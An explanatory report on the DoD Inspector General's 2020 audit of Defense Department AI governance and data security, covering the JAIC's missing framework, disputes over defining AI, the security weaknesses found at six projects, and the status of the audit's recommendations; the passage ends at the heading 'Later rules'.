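# The Pentagon Inspector General's 2020 audit of how the Department of Defense governed and protected its AI

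## What the Joint AI Center had been told to deliver, 2018 to early 2020

The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (OIG) issued its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (DODIG-2020-098) on June 29, 2020. The report covers how the department managed its artificial intelligence (AI) projects and how well it secured their data. The first of its two findings concerns the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department set up in 2018 to coordinate its AI work and merged into a larger office in 2022. The OIG concluded that by March 2020 the JAIC had taken few steps toward a governance framework for AI, meaning arrangements for setting direction, establishing standards and prioritizing investments across the department. The second finding is that all six AI projects the auditors inspected had security weaknesses.

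The auditors originally planned to look for gaps in how the department governed and protected its AI and held ownership rights over it. When they began, they found no department-wide framework to examine. Each component (a military service, agency or office within the DoD) was developing and coordinating its own projects. The auditors instead assessed how far the department had got in building a framework, which has to be judged against what the JAIC's superiors had asked it to do, and by when.

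### How an Inspector General's audit works

The OIG audits the department independently and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. Its auditors gather evidence through interviews, site visits and a review of laws and policies, which for this audit took from April 2019 to March 2020. They then send a draft report to the offices concerned. The final report includes the offices' written replies, known as management comments, and the OIG's response to each. The OIG may revise its recommendations after reading the comments, and in this audit it moved one set to a different official after learning that the first had no authority to carry them out. It sent out the draft on March 30, 2020, and issued the final report three months later.

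A recommendation is then unresolved if the office has neither agreed to it nor proposed an action that would meet it, resolved once the office has done either, and closed only when the OIG has verified that the office took the action. The term "resolved" is misleading to outsiders, because an office can have all its recommendations resolved without having fixed anything. On the day of publication, 23 of the audit's recommendations were resolved, eight were unresolved and three were closed, counting each office's share of a recommendation separately. Offices had 30 days to respond on the unresolved recommendations and 90 days to send proof of action on the resolved ones.

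### Three sets of instructions

On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed a memorandum directing the department's Chief Information Officer (the DoD CIO), Dana Deasy, to establish the JAIC. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a RAND Corporation study that the JAIC commissioned, traces the idea to the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers that had earlier proposed a central, well-resourced organization for applied AI research. The JAIC's job was to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its use and synchronize the department's AI efforts. Components were to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year.

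Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as oversight of almost all AI work in the services and defense agencies. The memorandum itself only "highly encouraged" components to collaborate with the JAIC when they started new projects. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told a Senate subcommittee in his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), that the JAIC would not control the execution or funding of the services' projects.

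The OIG sorted the JAIC's duties by where they came from. One group came from Congress, in section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The President signed it on August 13, 2018, about seven weeks after the founding memorandum. In the OIG's list, section 238 called for:

- a definition of AI for use within the DoD
- a detailed strategic plan for developing AI and moving it into operational use, and faster fielding
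- classification guidance for all of the department's AI-related activities
- ethical and legal policies for developing and using AI
- a policy to govern and oversee AI and machine learning

Classification guidance here means a security classification guide, a written record of which information about a program counts as classified and at what level.

Section 238 already contains a definition of AI, but as Tarraf and colleagues point out, Congress wrote it for the purposes of the legislation and in the same section told the Secretary of Defense to produce another for the department's use. The existing definition covers artificial systems that can do their work "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", as well as those that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. The auditors quoted only this part; Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National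 Defense Authorization Act* counts five separate formulations in the same subsection. In the meantime, the auditors used the existing definition to drop unsuitable projects from their sample.

A more important complication for judging the JAIC is that the act assigned these duties to the Secretary of Defense and to a senior official whom the Secretary had to designate. The auditors listed them as the JAIC's duties, but they became the JAIC's only when the department gave the official's role to the JAIC's director.

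The department's 2018 AI Strategy gave the JAIC further duties and made it the focal point for carrying out the strategy. The department sent a classified version to Congress in June 2018 and released an unclassified summary in February 2019, so the audit gives both dates. The JAIC was to deliver AI for key missions such as predictive maintenance and supply, and to build a central repository of tools so that components could develop and experiment on their own. It was also to train an AI workforce, work with companies, universities and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. Tarraf and colleagues complained that the strategy had no baselines or metrics, so nobody could measure progress.

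The Deputy Secretary of Defense gave the JAIC its remaining instructions. It was to run National Mission Initiatives, which were large projects applying AI to urgent and closely related problems, and to set up a department-wide cloud environment with shared data and tools. It was also to collaborate with government, industry, academia and foreign allies. Finally, it was to develop a governance framework and standards for AI, and the audit's first finding centered on this duty.

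### The deadlines

In an appendix the DoD Inspector General laid out the dates that the JAIC and its superiors had to meet. Most of them slipped.

| Due | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 27, 2018 | List of first mission initiatives, resourcing plans for fiscal 2018 and 2019, staffing needs | Most items arrived on September 28; the OIG could not determine whether the fiscal 2018 information ever did |
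| January 1, 2019 | A provisional JAIC, with staff on loan | Missed |
| August 13, 2019 | A definition of AI for the DoD | None existed by March 2020 |
| August 13, 2019 | Designation of the senior official for AI | The Deputy Secretary designated the JAIC Director on October 2, 2019 |
| October 1, 2019 | A fully operational JAIC, with permanent staff | Missed; the DoD CIO later expected full staffing by June 30, 2020 |
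| March 30, 2020 | A plan with a formal AI policy, roles and responsibilities, and a governance structure | JAIC officials told the auditors that the framework would come later |

The JAIC was not responsible for all of these failures, because the act required the Secretary to deliver both the definition and the designation. The designation came seven weeks late, which left the JAIC's director just under six months to produce the policy, roles and structure with the technical director for AI in the department's research and engineering office.

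The plan in the last row was due on March 30, 2020, the date on the OIG's draft report, so the auditors had reached their view before the deadline expired. They relied on JAIC officials, who acknowledged that they were behind schedule and did not intend to issue a framework until later. The published report redacts the new date, as C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020) noted at the time. But the audit's timeline shows that the DoD CIO expected the JAIC to have the framework fully in place by June 30, 2020.

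### Why the framework came last

JAIC officials told the auditors that the governance requirements were the responsibility of the designated senior official, and that no one had been designated until October 2019. Without a designation, they said, the JAIC had no authority to coordinate AI activities across the department.

This is a fair reading of the law for the duties in section 238, and it has some outside support. Tarraf and colleagues, who held their government interviews between April and August 2019, found that the JAIC could neither direct investments nor halt programs that departed from the strategy. It could catalogue the department's AI projects, but they doubted that a catalogue would do much to spread AI. The JAIC was paying for the study and stood to gain from its conclusion, which nevertheless agrees with what the JAIC's director had already told the Senate about control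 and funding.

The missing designation probably slowed the JAIC down, but it can't explain the whole delay in the governance framework. The instruction to develop it came from the Deputy Secretary and did not depend on the act. In March 2019, General Shanahan testified that the JAIC was using the language of section 238 to help frame its roles and functions. In May, five months before the designation, the DoD CIO said that the JAIC would develop a framework and standards. Drafting a framework also takes less authority than enforcing one.

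Another part was a choice of priorities, which Shanahan described openly. The JAIC's "primary focus" was delivering projects. It wanted early wins that showed practical results, and it expected to develop the shared data, tools and standards gradually from them. There is a case for this order, since a new office with no results would struggle to persuade the services. As a result, though, the services kept starting AI projects without common rules.

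The JAIC spent much of its early effort on staffing. It had no confirmed director until December 2018, six months after its founding. People on loan from other parts of the department filled its first 27 positions for up to six months at a time. Its deputy director told the auditors that the constant turnover would make it hard to meet the mission, so the JAIC began hiring permanent staff for those positions. It was also growing. Tarraf and colleagues reported 75 authorized positions for fiscal 2020 and new chiefs for science, technology and acquisition.

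The JAIC's mission projects began with maintenance and disaster relief. For maintenance, it set out to predict how much useful life remained in a part or subsystem, starting with the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations forces, for which it had enough data to train algorithms. For disaster relief, it reused tools and lessons from Project Maven, an earlier DoD program that applied AI to images and video, to help federal responders during wildfires and hurricanes. Shanahan also listed early initiatives in intelligence analysis, including Maven's own work, and in detecting intruders on the department's networks.

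### The ethical principles

The DoD Inspector General counted ethics among the areas where the JAIC had made progress, although most of the drafting was done outside the center. In July 2018 the department's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for the ethical use of AI. The Board held roundtables and public listening sessions in January, March and April 2019, with input from the JAIC, and approved its proposal at a public meeting on October 31. Under the principles, people should exercise appropriate levels of judgment when they develop, deploy and use AI. The department should take steps to avoid unintended bias that could harm individuals, and it should test the safety and security of AI systems throughout their life cycles.

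The Board added 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice. They included a department-wide steering committee to keep AI projects consistent with the principles, a classification of the department's AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, and a way to assess whether the department was applying the principles properly. Because the Board was advisory, the principles had no official standing until the DoD adopted them on February 24, 2020, shortly before the auditors finished their work.

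Adopting the principles met part of section 238's requirement for ethical and legal policy, but it gave project managers little practical guidance. For example, the phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment does not specify how much judgment a given system needs, and the principles do not specify when developers need consent to use personal data. The OIG wanted separate legal and privacy standards for such questions.

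### The RAND study

Section 238 also required the designated official to conduct a study and report to the congressional defense committees within a year. The official was to review advances in AI and the department's competitiveness in it, consult experts inside and outside government, and recommend how the department should organize itself, recruit talent, direct its investments and set data standards. Nobody held the designation in December 2018, when the JAIC's director asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to conduct the study "in the spirit of" the requirement.

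In January 2019 the RAND team met the congressional staffers who had drafted the provision. The staffers wanted an independent look at whether the department was in a position to build and buy AI, and perhaps some "myth busting". They already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and did not want a ranking against rival powers, though the provision seems to call for one. Tarraf and colleagues drew on 68 interviews in the DoD and other federal bodies, 34 in industry and academia, six historical case studies, and a non-public review of the department's AI investments. They left out ethical principles at the JAIC's request because the Board was already handling them.

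The government interviews ran until August 29, 2019, past the act's deadline for completing the study, which RAND published in December. RAND found the department "significantly challenged" on every dimension it examined, from organization and data to talent, and made 11 recommendations. The auditors, who were still at work, compared the study with their own interviews. They thought a governance framework needed six elements, and RAND had also identified four of these as critical, though it doubted that a single department-wide definition of AI was feasible or helpful.

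## What the audit found about governance, and how the Center answered

The Department of Defense had no overall framework for governing its AI, so the auditors could only measure progress toward one. To do that, they first had to work out what a framework should contain.

The auditors questioned the people responsible for AI in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. They also questioned those at two smaller organizations: the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing military systems. They drew six elements of AI governance from the answers and the study by Tarraf and colleagues: a standard definition of AI, a security classification guide, a way to track AI projects, a place to share data, standards for legal and privacy questions, and a strategy for collaboration.

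The list is partly a matter of judgment, and the DoD Inspector General did not present it as complete. Much of it follows from instructions the JAIC already had. But it contains nothing on testing, so a framework could have included all six elements and still let a component field an inadequately tested system. Tarraf and colleagues considered testing one of the department's most serious problems and judged existing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications performed properly and safely.

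### Counting the projects

The auditors started from a list of 456 AI projects compiled by Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the office that analyzes the department's spending plans. CAPE had begun collecting the information in April 2018, almost a year before the auditors received the list in March 2019. In April 2019, the auditors asked 23 components to report their current projects, and the answers reduced the total to 446 across 18 components. Some projects on CAPE's list had ended, so the DoD Inspector General judged the list too unreliable to show how many AI projects the department had.

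The two totals are close, but the OIG did not publish how many projects were added to or dropped from the list, so the turnover could have been much larger than ten. The newer figure is also uncertain because each component reported whatever it considered to be AI. When the auditors followed up on projects they had picked for security inspections, some did not fit the definition in section 238. FedScoop, in *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better*, concluded that the DoD did not know how many AI projects it had under way.

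### The six missing elements

The auditors based their case for a standard definition of AI on the definitions that five components gave them. The Army's AI task force described an automated system that learns on its own and performs multiple tasks using machine learning. This leaves out any system that only follows rules written by programmers, and apparently any system that does a single job. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's definition, which it had not formally approved, required a system to solve problems without explicit programming and adapt to new situations. The Navy and Air Force definitions were broader and covered computers that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. The Strategic Capabilities Office had the broadest definition: "The rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making." It does not mention computers, so it could also cover analysis done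 entirely by people.

People within a single component disagreed too. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's manager said it used predefined flight formations and was an autonomy project. A contractor for the Office of Naval Research identified an unmanned vehicle project as AI, while the office's AI lead called it an autonomy project that used AI to identify images from sensors.

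The lead engineer on an Army project told the auditors that his biggest governance problem was the lack of a security classification guide. He found it hard to tell when publicly available information used in an AI system became DoD data that needed extra protection. Ordinary-looking data can also be sensitive. A predictive maintenance tool, for example, learns from sensor readings and past breakdowns, and the auditors listed failure rates and spare parts among the details that might need protection under such a guide.

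The auditors' evidence on project tracking was CAPE's outdated list. They argued that the JAIC could not coordinate projects it did not know about, and gave suicide prevention as an example of where better collaboration might help. The Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide, and one of its analysts said the Army was using data analytics for a similar purpose. The auditors suggested a joint tool that any service could use.

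This is weak evidence of duplication, since it comes from one analyst in one service, and the auditors did not report whether the Army's work involved AI. In its comments on the draft, the Marine Corps asked the OIG to add that the services should build a joint tool only if it was technically feasible and a better use of money. The OIG did not add this qualification. However, the Marine Corps conceded that not every service could see every project, which supports the more general point.

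The DoD Inspector General found that by March 2020 the JAIC had taken no steps toward the central repository of data and tools that the AI Strategy required. Officials from the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Strategic Capabilities Office said the department would benefit from one. Tarraf and colleagues had also identified access to data as an obstacle. They added that users could not always trace or understand the department's data and that data from different systems did not always work together, problems that a repository would not solve by itself.

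On legal standards, the auditors gave the example of an AI-controlled vehicle that fails to identify an object and makes a deadly decision, raising the question of who is legally responsible. Their more immediate concern was privacy. A Marine Corps analyst had set up a process to remove names and birthdays before data entered a research environment run by a contractor. Existing privacy law applied to such projects, but without AI-specific standards, each project's team had to work out the details.

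The OIG warned that the military could lose its competitive advantage if it managed AI projects poorly, and C4ISRNET opened its story with this warning. The auditors showed convincingly that the elements of a framework were missing, but they only predicted the harm. They gave no example of a missing framework causing a project to fail or the department to waste money.

### The Chief Information Officer's reply

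The OIG turned the six elements into one recommendation with seven parts, addressed to the JAIC's director. The DoD CIO, answering on the director's behalf, agreed with four parts and partially agreed with three.

| Part | What the OIG wanted | The DoD CIO's reply | The OIG's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1.a | A standard definition of AI, updated at least once a year | Partially agreed; the department should keep the wording of the 2018 AI Strategy | Unresolved |
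| A.1.b | A security classification guide for data that AI projects use and produce | Partially agreed; the JAIC was writing a guide for the data it produced or modified | Unresolved |
| A.1.c | A baseline inventory of AI projects | Agreed; the JAIC and CAPE had collected one in 2019 | Resolved, pending a copy and an account of how the JAIC had checked it |
| A.1.d | A process for tracking and reporting projects, with components validating the list | Agreed; components now had to report AI spending in a yearly budget document, and the JAIC would hold biannual portfolio reviews from mid-2020 | Resolved, pending results of the first review |
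| A.1.e | A central repository for tools, data and policies | Agreed; the JAIC had designed one, the Joint Common Foundation | Resolved, pending a working repository and a process for updating it |
| A.1.f | Standards for legal and privacy questions | Partially agreed; cases differ too much for one standard, so the JAIC preferred operating procedures | Resolved, pending signed procedures |
| A.1.g | A strategy for finding similar projects and promoting collaboration | Agreed; more staff in fiscal 2021, early contact with users and program offices, and the portfolio reviews would help | Resolved, pending the strategy itself |

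The OIG was fairly generous in calling recommendations "resolved". For A.1.g, it asked for a strategy and received a list of activities that might contribute to one. It also accepted the CIO's statement that Tarraf and colleagues had verified the inventory. Tarraf and colleagues describe using CAPE's raw data to assess how much the department was investing in AI and over what period, which is different from checking that each project on the list existed.

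A larger difficulty is that three of the resolved parts depended on an unresolved one, the definition of AI. Components cannot produce a consistent inventory, report their AI spending or find similar projects elsewhere if they disagree about what AI is. The DoD Inspector General recognized this for the inventory, and it was one reason the auditors insisted on a definition.

The CIO also complained that the OIG's report did not fully reflect what the JAIC had done over the previous year. The JAIC had given the Deputy Secretary a plan for carrying out the AI Strategy, which included chartering an AI Executive Steering Group, an AI Working Group and nine subcommittees. One subcommittee would deal with responsible AI, the department's name for putting its ethical principles into practice. The others would cover:

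- the AI workforce
- technical standards
- enterprise infrastructure
- test and evaluation
- acquisition, and engagement with academia and industry
- international engagement
- intelligence and security
- intelligent automation

He had a point. On November 7, 2019, the JAIC gave the auditors a draft memorandum to establish the steering group. The OIG mentioned the draft in the report's timeline but not in the finding's account of the JAIC's achievements. The planned committees also covered some topics that the six elements did not, including testing. But setting up a committee on technical standards would not by itself produce the standards. The OIG replied that it had acknowledged the JAIC's progress and that the framework still needed all six elements.

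After the audit was published, JAIC spokesperson Arlo Abrahamson told C4ISRNET that the center had already begun implementing a framework that addressed the findings. He called the steering group and its committees "a key pillar" of that work.

FedScoop noted that much of the audit echoed RAND's criticism. The two overlapped on coordination, but the OIG's recommendation did not deal with the JAIC's lack of authority, which was central to RAND's study. Tarraf and colleagues had proposed two remedies. The department could give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably require help from Congress. Or it could set up a council of the JAIC's director and one AI leader from each service, and strengthen a central AI office within each service. Under either option, the director would address the Deputy Secretary's management forum at least once a year.

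The planned steering group resembled the council. But even if the JAIC had completed all seven parts of Recommendation A.1, it would have had no power to stop one military service from duplicating another's project.

### The dispute over the definition

Tarraf and colleagues had asked 21 of their interviewees whether the department would benefit from a single definition of AI. Eleven said yes, six said no and four had mixed feelings. Supporters thought it would help the department set common objectives and manage its spending and talent. Sceptics said that what counts as AI keeps changing, and that the services would interpret any definition in their own way.

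The study's position was closer to that of the sceptics. A definition based on goals, such as doing what normally requires human intelligence, is too vague to show which investments count. One based on techniques goes out of date as the field changes, and one based on capabilities has a similar problem because nobody can reliably predict what the technology will do next. Tarraf and colleagues thought the department needed some basic agreement on what to count as AI when it tallied its investments and talent, but they doubted that a department-wide definition would produce this, "no matter how carefully crafted".

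The CIO cited the study to argue, more bluntly, that enforcing a department-wide definition would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. He also said the department already had a definition. In January 2019 the JAIC had recommended using the wording of the 2018 AI Strategy, and the steering group had agreed. He thought changing it would be counterproductive, and that the steering group should decide whether and when to do so.

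As the OIG noticed, these arguments do not fit together well. It is odd to defend a single definition while arguing that having one is unhelpful. The conflict is sharper than the OIG described. The Strategy defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and Tarraf and colleagues had used almost the same words as an example of a definition with no practical purpose.

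The OIG's main objection was that neither the CIO nor the JAIC had told the components about the decision. The evidence supports this, since only one of the five components, the Air Force, gave the auditors the Strategy's wording, although the department had published it in February 2019. The steering group also seems to have agreed late, because in November 2019 the JAIC was still drafting the memorandum to establish the group.

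A well-publicized definition might not have solved the problem. The missile project that managers disagreed about belonged to the Air Force, the one service that had adopted the Strategy's wording. In the Navy case, the AI lead accepted that the vehicle used AI to identify images but still did not consider it an AI project. A definition of AI does not settle how much AI a project must use to count as an AI project, so the department also needed a rule for deciding which projects to count.

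The DoD Inspector General argued more convincingly that a definition would at least help the department account for its investments. Aspen Digital makes a similar case for the definition in section 238, arguing that its most important function is coordination across an enormous bureaucracy. Part of that definition had been good enough to screen the auditors' own sample, with people contacting project managers to apply it. This supports a working definition with a particular use, which is close to what RAND had in mind.

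The demand for yearly updates is harder to defend. In the finding, the auditors asked the JAIC only to consider an update each year, but in the recommendation they called for a definition "that is updated at least annually". If the definition changed every year, the department would struggle to compare one year's inventory with the next.

As a compromise, the Navy's deputy chief for information warfare suggested types or tiers of AI based on how a component applied it, because he thought a single definition risked being too broad. He added that a definition used for oversight or funding would need enough detail for the services to apply it correctly. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also wanted tiers, because it feared that contractors on even a small project would have to meet every security standard once the project counted as AI.

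The OIG was right to reject the agency's argument. Federal security standards already call for controls that fit the risk, and the rules the auditors applied cover all information technology, whether or not it involves AI. The Navy's suggestion was more useful. Tarraf and colleagues had already sorted military AI into three categories, ranging from office systems such as personnel management to weapons that must work fast in hostile conditions. They warned that the boundaries were fuzzy, but such categories would at least separate projects that need different levels of oversight.

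The OIG agreed with the Navy that a single definition of AI could be too broad. It asked the JAIC to work with the components on a definition detailed enough to manage their portfolios, and left the recommendation unresolved. NASA also lacked a common definition, and in 2023 its inspector general found three in use there.

### The dispute over the classification guide

Both sides wanted a guide, but they disagreed about which data it should cover. The CIO said the JAIC was already writing one, drawing on the guide Project Maven had developed in 2017. The Secretary of Defense had given the JAIC's director authority to classify information up to top secret. But when the JAIC used another organization's data, it would follow that organization's guidance unless the JAIC had explicitly modified the data. The CIO therefore asked the OIG to delete "used and" from the phrase "data used and produced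 for AI projects".

This request makes sense in principle, because the Army knows better than the JAIC what an enemy could learn from its helicopter data, and two guides for the same data could conflict. In his own comments, the director of the Army's AI task force wanted overarching guidance from the JAIC but opposed a single policy for everything, since AI data ranges from fully releasable to highly classified.

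The DoD Inspector General refused to make the change, because section 238 calls for classification guidance for all of the department's AI-related activities and the JAIC's director was now the official responsible for it. The OIG's position was stronger here than on the definition, where the CIO could at least say that the department had already chosen one. To address the worry about conflicting guides, the OIG wanted the JAIC's guide to serve as a baseline from which components would develop guides for their own projects.

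The Army engineer's problem shows why the two words mattered. He was unsure about public information that his Army project used, so a guide limited to data that the JAIC produced or modified would not have helped him.

Even a complete classification guide would have left some risks unaddressed, because a guide can establish that a model is sensitive but does not make it harder to attack. The Army task force director warned that attackers could reverse engineer an AI model to find its weaknesses and recover aspects of the data behind it, and that nobody can predict how an AI system will behave in every situation. The OIG replied that action on Recommendation A.1.b should address his concerns.

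## What the audit found about the security of AI data, and what was fixed

The auditors based their second finding on visits to six of the 446 projects on their list. They sorted the list into six groups: the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force, defense agencies and field activities, and research and academia. They shuffled each group with Excel's random number function and took the project at the top. If it didn't meet the definition of AI in section 238, or held no DoD data, they tried the next one down.

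The auditors visited one project in each military service and two at contractors, one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and one for the Strategic Capabilities Office. The shuffling stopped the auditors from picking projects they expected to do badly, but it did not make the six representative. Each group got one visit however many projects it contained, and the DoD Inspector General did not publish the group sizes, so nobody can weight the results. Six is also a very small sample. Even if the auditors had drawn six projects at random from the whole list and found all of them weak, the true share of weak projects could plausibly have been as low as 60 percent. The Inspector General called the sample "nonstatistical" and did not estimate a rate for the department.

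### Sixteen weaknesses

The auditors used two security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): SP 800-53, which covers federal information systems, and SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on the systems of contractors and other outside organizations. The DoD adds stricter requirements for its own systems. Users must log in with either multifactor authentication, such as a card and a PIN, or a password of at least 15 characters, and screens must lock after 15 minutes without activity. SP 800-171 also requires contractors' screens to lock, but it does not specify the number of minutes.

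| Weakness | Military services (of four) | Contractors (of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication or strong passwords not enforced | 2 (Marine Corps, Air Force) | 1 (Defense Threat Reduction Agency's) |
| User activity not properly monitored | 2 (Army, Marine Corps) | 1 (Strategic Capabilities Office's) |
| Virus scans incomplete | 0 | 1 (Strategic Capabilities Office's) |
| Network not scanned for vulnerabilities | 0 | 1 (Defense Threat Reduction Agency's) |
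| Inadequate session locks | 1 (Air Force) | 2 |
| Inadequate physical security | 3 (Army, Marine Corps, Navy) | 2 |

The two contractors had as many weaknesses between them as the four services, with four each. The Navy had only one, and disputed it.

Staff on the Marine Corps project needed an electronic access card to enter the server room, but a master key bypassed the card reader, and the auditors found that key unattended on a desk. The server racks were not secured either. The project's chief analyst said he had forgotten to lock up the key. He also saw no threat to the network, because it had no internet connection and he trusted the people working on it. The auditors replied that authorized staff could easily commit theft, sabotage or espionage.

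Several failures came from settings that nobody had tested. The administrator at the Strategic Capabilities Office's contractor had set workstations to lock after 15 minutes but never confirmed that they did. The antivirus software skipped subfolders, and he was unsure whether it could scan them. He corrected the lock settings while the auditors were there, and they later verified that the scans covered subfolders.

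A network engineer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's contractor said he did not scan for vulnerabilities because the company had set no date for installing the software on its workstations. The agency later said that the contractor did scan its network every week but had left out some equipment, and that the problems with logins and session locks affected only a few machines used for machine learning. If so, the contractor had probably left the machines doing the AI work out of its normal security routine.

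Physical security is the hardest part of the finding to assess because the OIG redacted the name of the main control it wanted. Its complaint about grainy images at the Army site suggests that the control was cameras. The Strategic Capabilities Office's contractor also had no visitor badges and did not monitor the entrance to its suite.

### Why the controls failed

The DoD Inspector General attributed the services' security weaknesses to the lack of a process for continually checking whether their controls worked or how a missing control might harm them. It said the contractors' weaknesses arose because contracting offices had not verified their compliance with SP 800-171, either before awarding the contracts or during the work.

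The OIG had already reported the second cause in July 2019, when it found the same failure among DoD contractors generally and learned that contracting offices did not track which companies held sensitive unclassified information. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's comments help explain why. Its staff said that contracting officers lacked the skills to judge what losing particular data would mean, and that the agency's cybersecurity office had neither the mandate nor the resources to inspect every vendor's site. The OIG agreed that contracting officers lacked those skills and pointed out that it had asked them to work with the offices that needed the contracted services, but it did not say who would pay for the inspections.

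None of the 16 weaknesses is specific to AI. The auditors would probably have found similar weaknesses at six other software projects. They did not test whether anyone could fool, corrupt or copy a model.

Only the director of the Army's AI task force raised the threats of reverse engineering and adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates a system's inputs to make it fail. He wanted the JAIC to work with bodies such as NIST on protections for weaknesses that ordinary information technology does not have. He also proposed that an Army security regulation cover "counter AI", meaning steps to protect data that units generate and inadvertently release to an enemy's AI. The OIG referred him to the Army's policy office for the regulation.

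The finding is about the security of computers that ran AI projects, which is narrower than the security of AI. Starting with basic security is still reasonable, because someone with full access to a system can take a model without a sophisticated attack.

### The objections

The Army command responsible for the inspected project said it held neither classified nor sensitive unclassified data, and that many of the controls were therefore not yet required. Its commanding general added that a project with a handful of staff might not represent the whole Army. He also said the auditors had told his staff at the end of their visit that the issues would be points to consider, and would become findings only when the facility processed classified data. The OIG replied that the project might use sensitive data later and that the Army needed to monitor all users regularly. It did not respond to his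 account of what the auditors had said.

The Navy objected that the disputed physical control was only an optional enhancement for its system, which it had rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. SP 800-53 sets baseline controls according to how much damage a breach would do, and enhancements beyond the baseline are optional. No DoD or Navy policy required the disputed control. The OIG answered that organizations must add controls where local conditions and risk assessments show a need. That is true, but the OIG cited no risk assessment showing a need for this one, and it did not show that the Navy had misread the baseline. The Navy therefore had the stronger argument on whether it had broken a rule.

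The Strategic Capabilities Office also rejected a physical control at its contractor's site. The building already had roving guards, a monitoring station staffed around the clock, badge readers and double-locked doors, and the office thought a further measure would be a poor use of money. The DoD Inspector General replied that guards can miss something in an area they have just patrolled, that badge records do not show someone who gets in without using a card, and that these measures do little about authorized insiders. The Inspector General said the office could instead sign a document accepting the risk.

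### Projects without sensitive data

The Army's objection points to a problem with the sample. The auditors said they had replaced projects that held no DoD data, yet the Navy project they inspected held none at the time. It was a cloud environment intended to store data from other AI projects, which had not yet moved to it. The Army and Air Force projects both used publicly available data. An Air Force administrator said the laboratory would move its project to a more secure DoD network if the data became sensitive.

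The auditors may have counted public data as DoD data once a project was using it. The Army engineer who wanted a classification guide had trouble with this same question. But that reading does not explain the Navy project. The OIG slightly revised the final report to reflect what the Navy had said, and kept the project in the sample.

The weaknesses at these sites were still worth reporting, because it is cheaper to secure a system before sensitive data arrives, and the Air Force's plan depended on someone noticing when its data had changed. But the OIG warned that attackers could steal information about "some of the Nation's most valuable AI technologies", and it did not show that these three sites, half its sample, held anything sensitive. The Marine Corps site and the two contractors provide better evidence for the warning.

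### What the offices did about it

In Recommendation B.1, the OIG asked the chief information officers of the four services to fix five kinds of weakness: logins (B.1.a), monitoring (B.1.b), session locks (B.1.c), the redacted physical control (B.1.d), and server rooms and keys (B.1.e). Each service received all five parts, whatever the auditors had found at its site. Recommendation B.2 covered the contractors. The OIG first addressed the part for the Strategic Capabilities Office to a contracting officer, then redirected it to the office's security director because the Department of the Interior had awarded the contract. The OIG made 34 recommendations in all, including seven on governance for the JAIC.

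| Office | Unresolved | Resolved | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Army | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Marine Corps | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Navy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Air Force | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Strategic Capabilities Office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 8 | 23 | 3 | 34 |

Of the three closures on publication day, only the one for virus scans at the Strategic Capabilities Office's contractor recorded a repair. The OIG closed the other two, both for the Marine Corps, because the auditors had confirmed on their visit that the site already complied. This is consistent with the finding on session locks but puzzling for the physical control, because the auditors had also listed the Marine Corps among the sites that lacked adequate physical monitoring.

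The five recommendations to the Navy were unresolved because it had disputed the finding without responding to the recommendations. This was a common problem. In the DoD OIG's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2021), 80 percent of the department's unresolved recommendations were unresolved because a component had not adequately explained what it would do.

The Army cited a cybersecurity regulation dated April 4, 2019, which already required the controls. The regulation predated the visits and had not been enough, so the OIG asked how the Army would enforce it. The Air Force promised a memorandum by July 1, 2020, reminding the officials who authorize its systems to follow existing guidance. The OIG was willing to close all five Air Force recommendations if the memorandum was suitable, without requiring evidence of changes at the laboratory it had inspected.

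The Marine Corps said that its project now required strong passwords on laptops, that the administrator checked the servers daily, and that the master key stayed in a safe. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency said its contractor had put locks on its server racks, fixed the session locks and begun issuing tokens that generate login codes. The OIG wanted documents from both showing that these measures were in place.

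By October 2025 the DoD OIG listed only three of the 34 recommendations as open: B.1.a, B.1.b and B.1.e. The list does not identify which service they apply to, but they almost certainly belong to the Marine Corps. Their reference numbers all end in 2, and the Marine Corps is the second service named in the recommendation. It was also the only service that had only those three parts left in 2020.

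The Air Force also seems to have finished late. It had promised its memorandum for the summer of 2020, but in May 2024 the DoD OIG still listed its recommendations on logins, session locks and server rooms as open. All three were off the list by October 2025.

An open recommendation does not prove that the Marine Corps still leaves keys on desks. Only paperwork could be missing, since the OIG had asked for fairly simple evidence, such as a copy of a login setting, some monitoring notes and a written confirmation. Five years is not an extraordinary delay, either. In March 2021, 12 of the Marine Corps's 54 open recommendations were more than five years old. One of them, from 2011, asked it to update an order on the security of small arms, and the DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows the order still under review. Still, the repairs to protect AI data were small, and the Marine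 Corps said in 2020 that it had made them.

### Later rules

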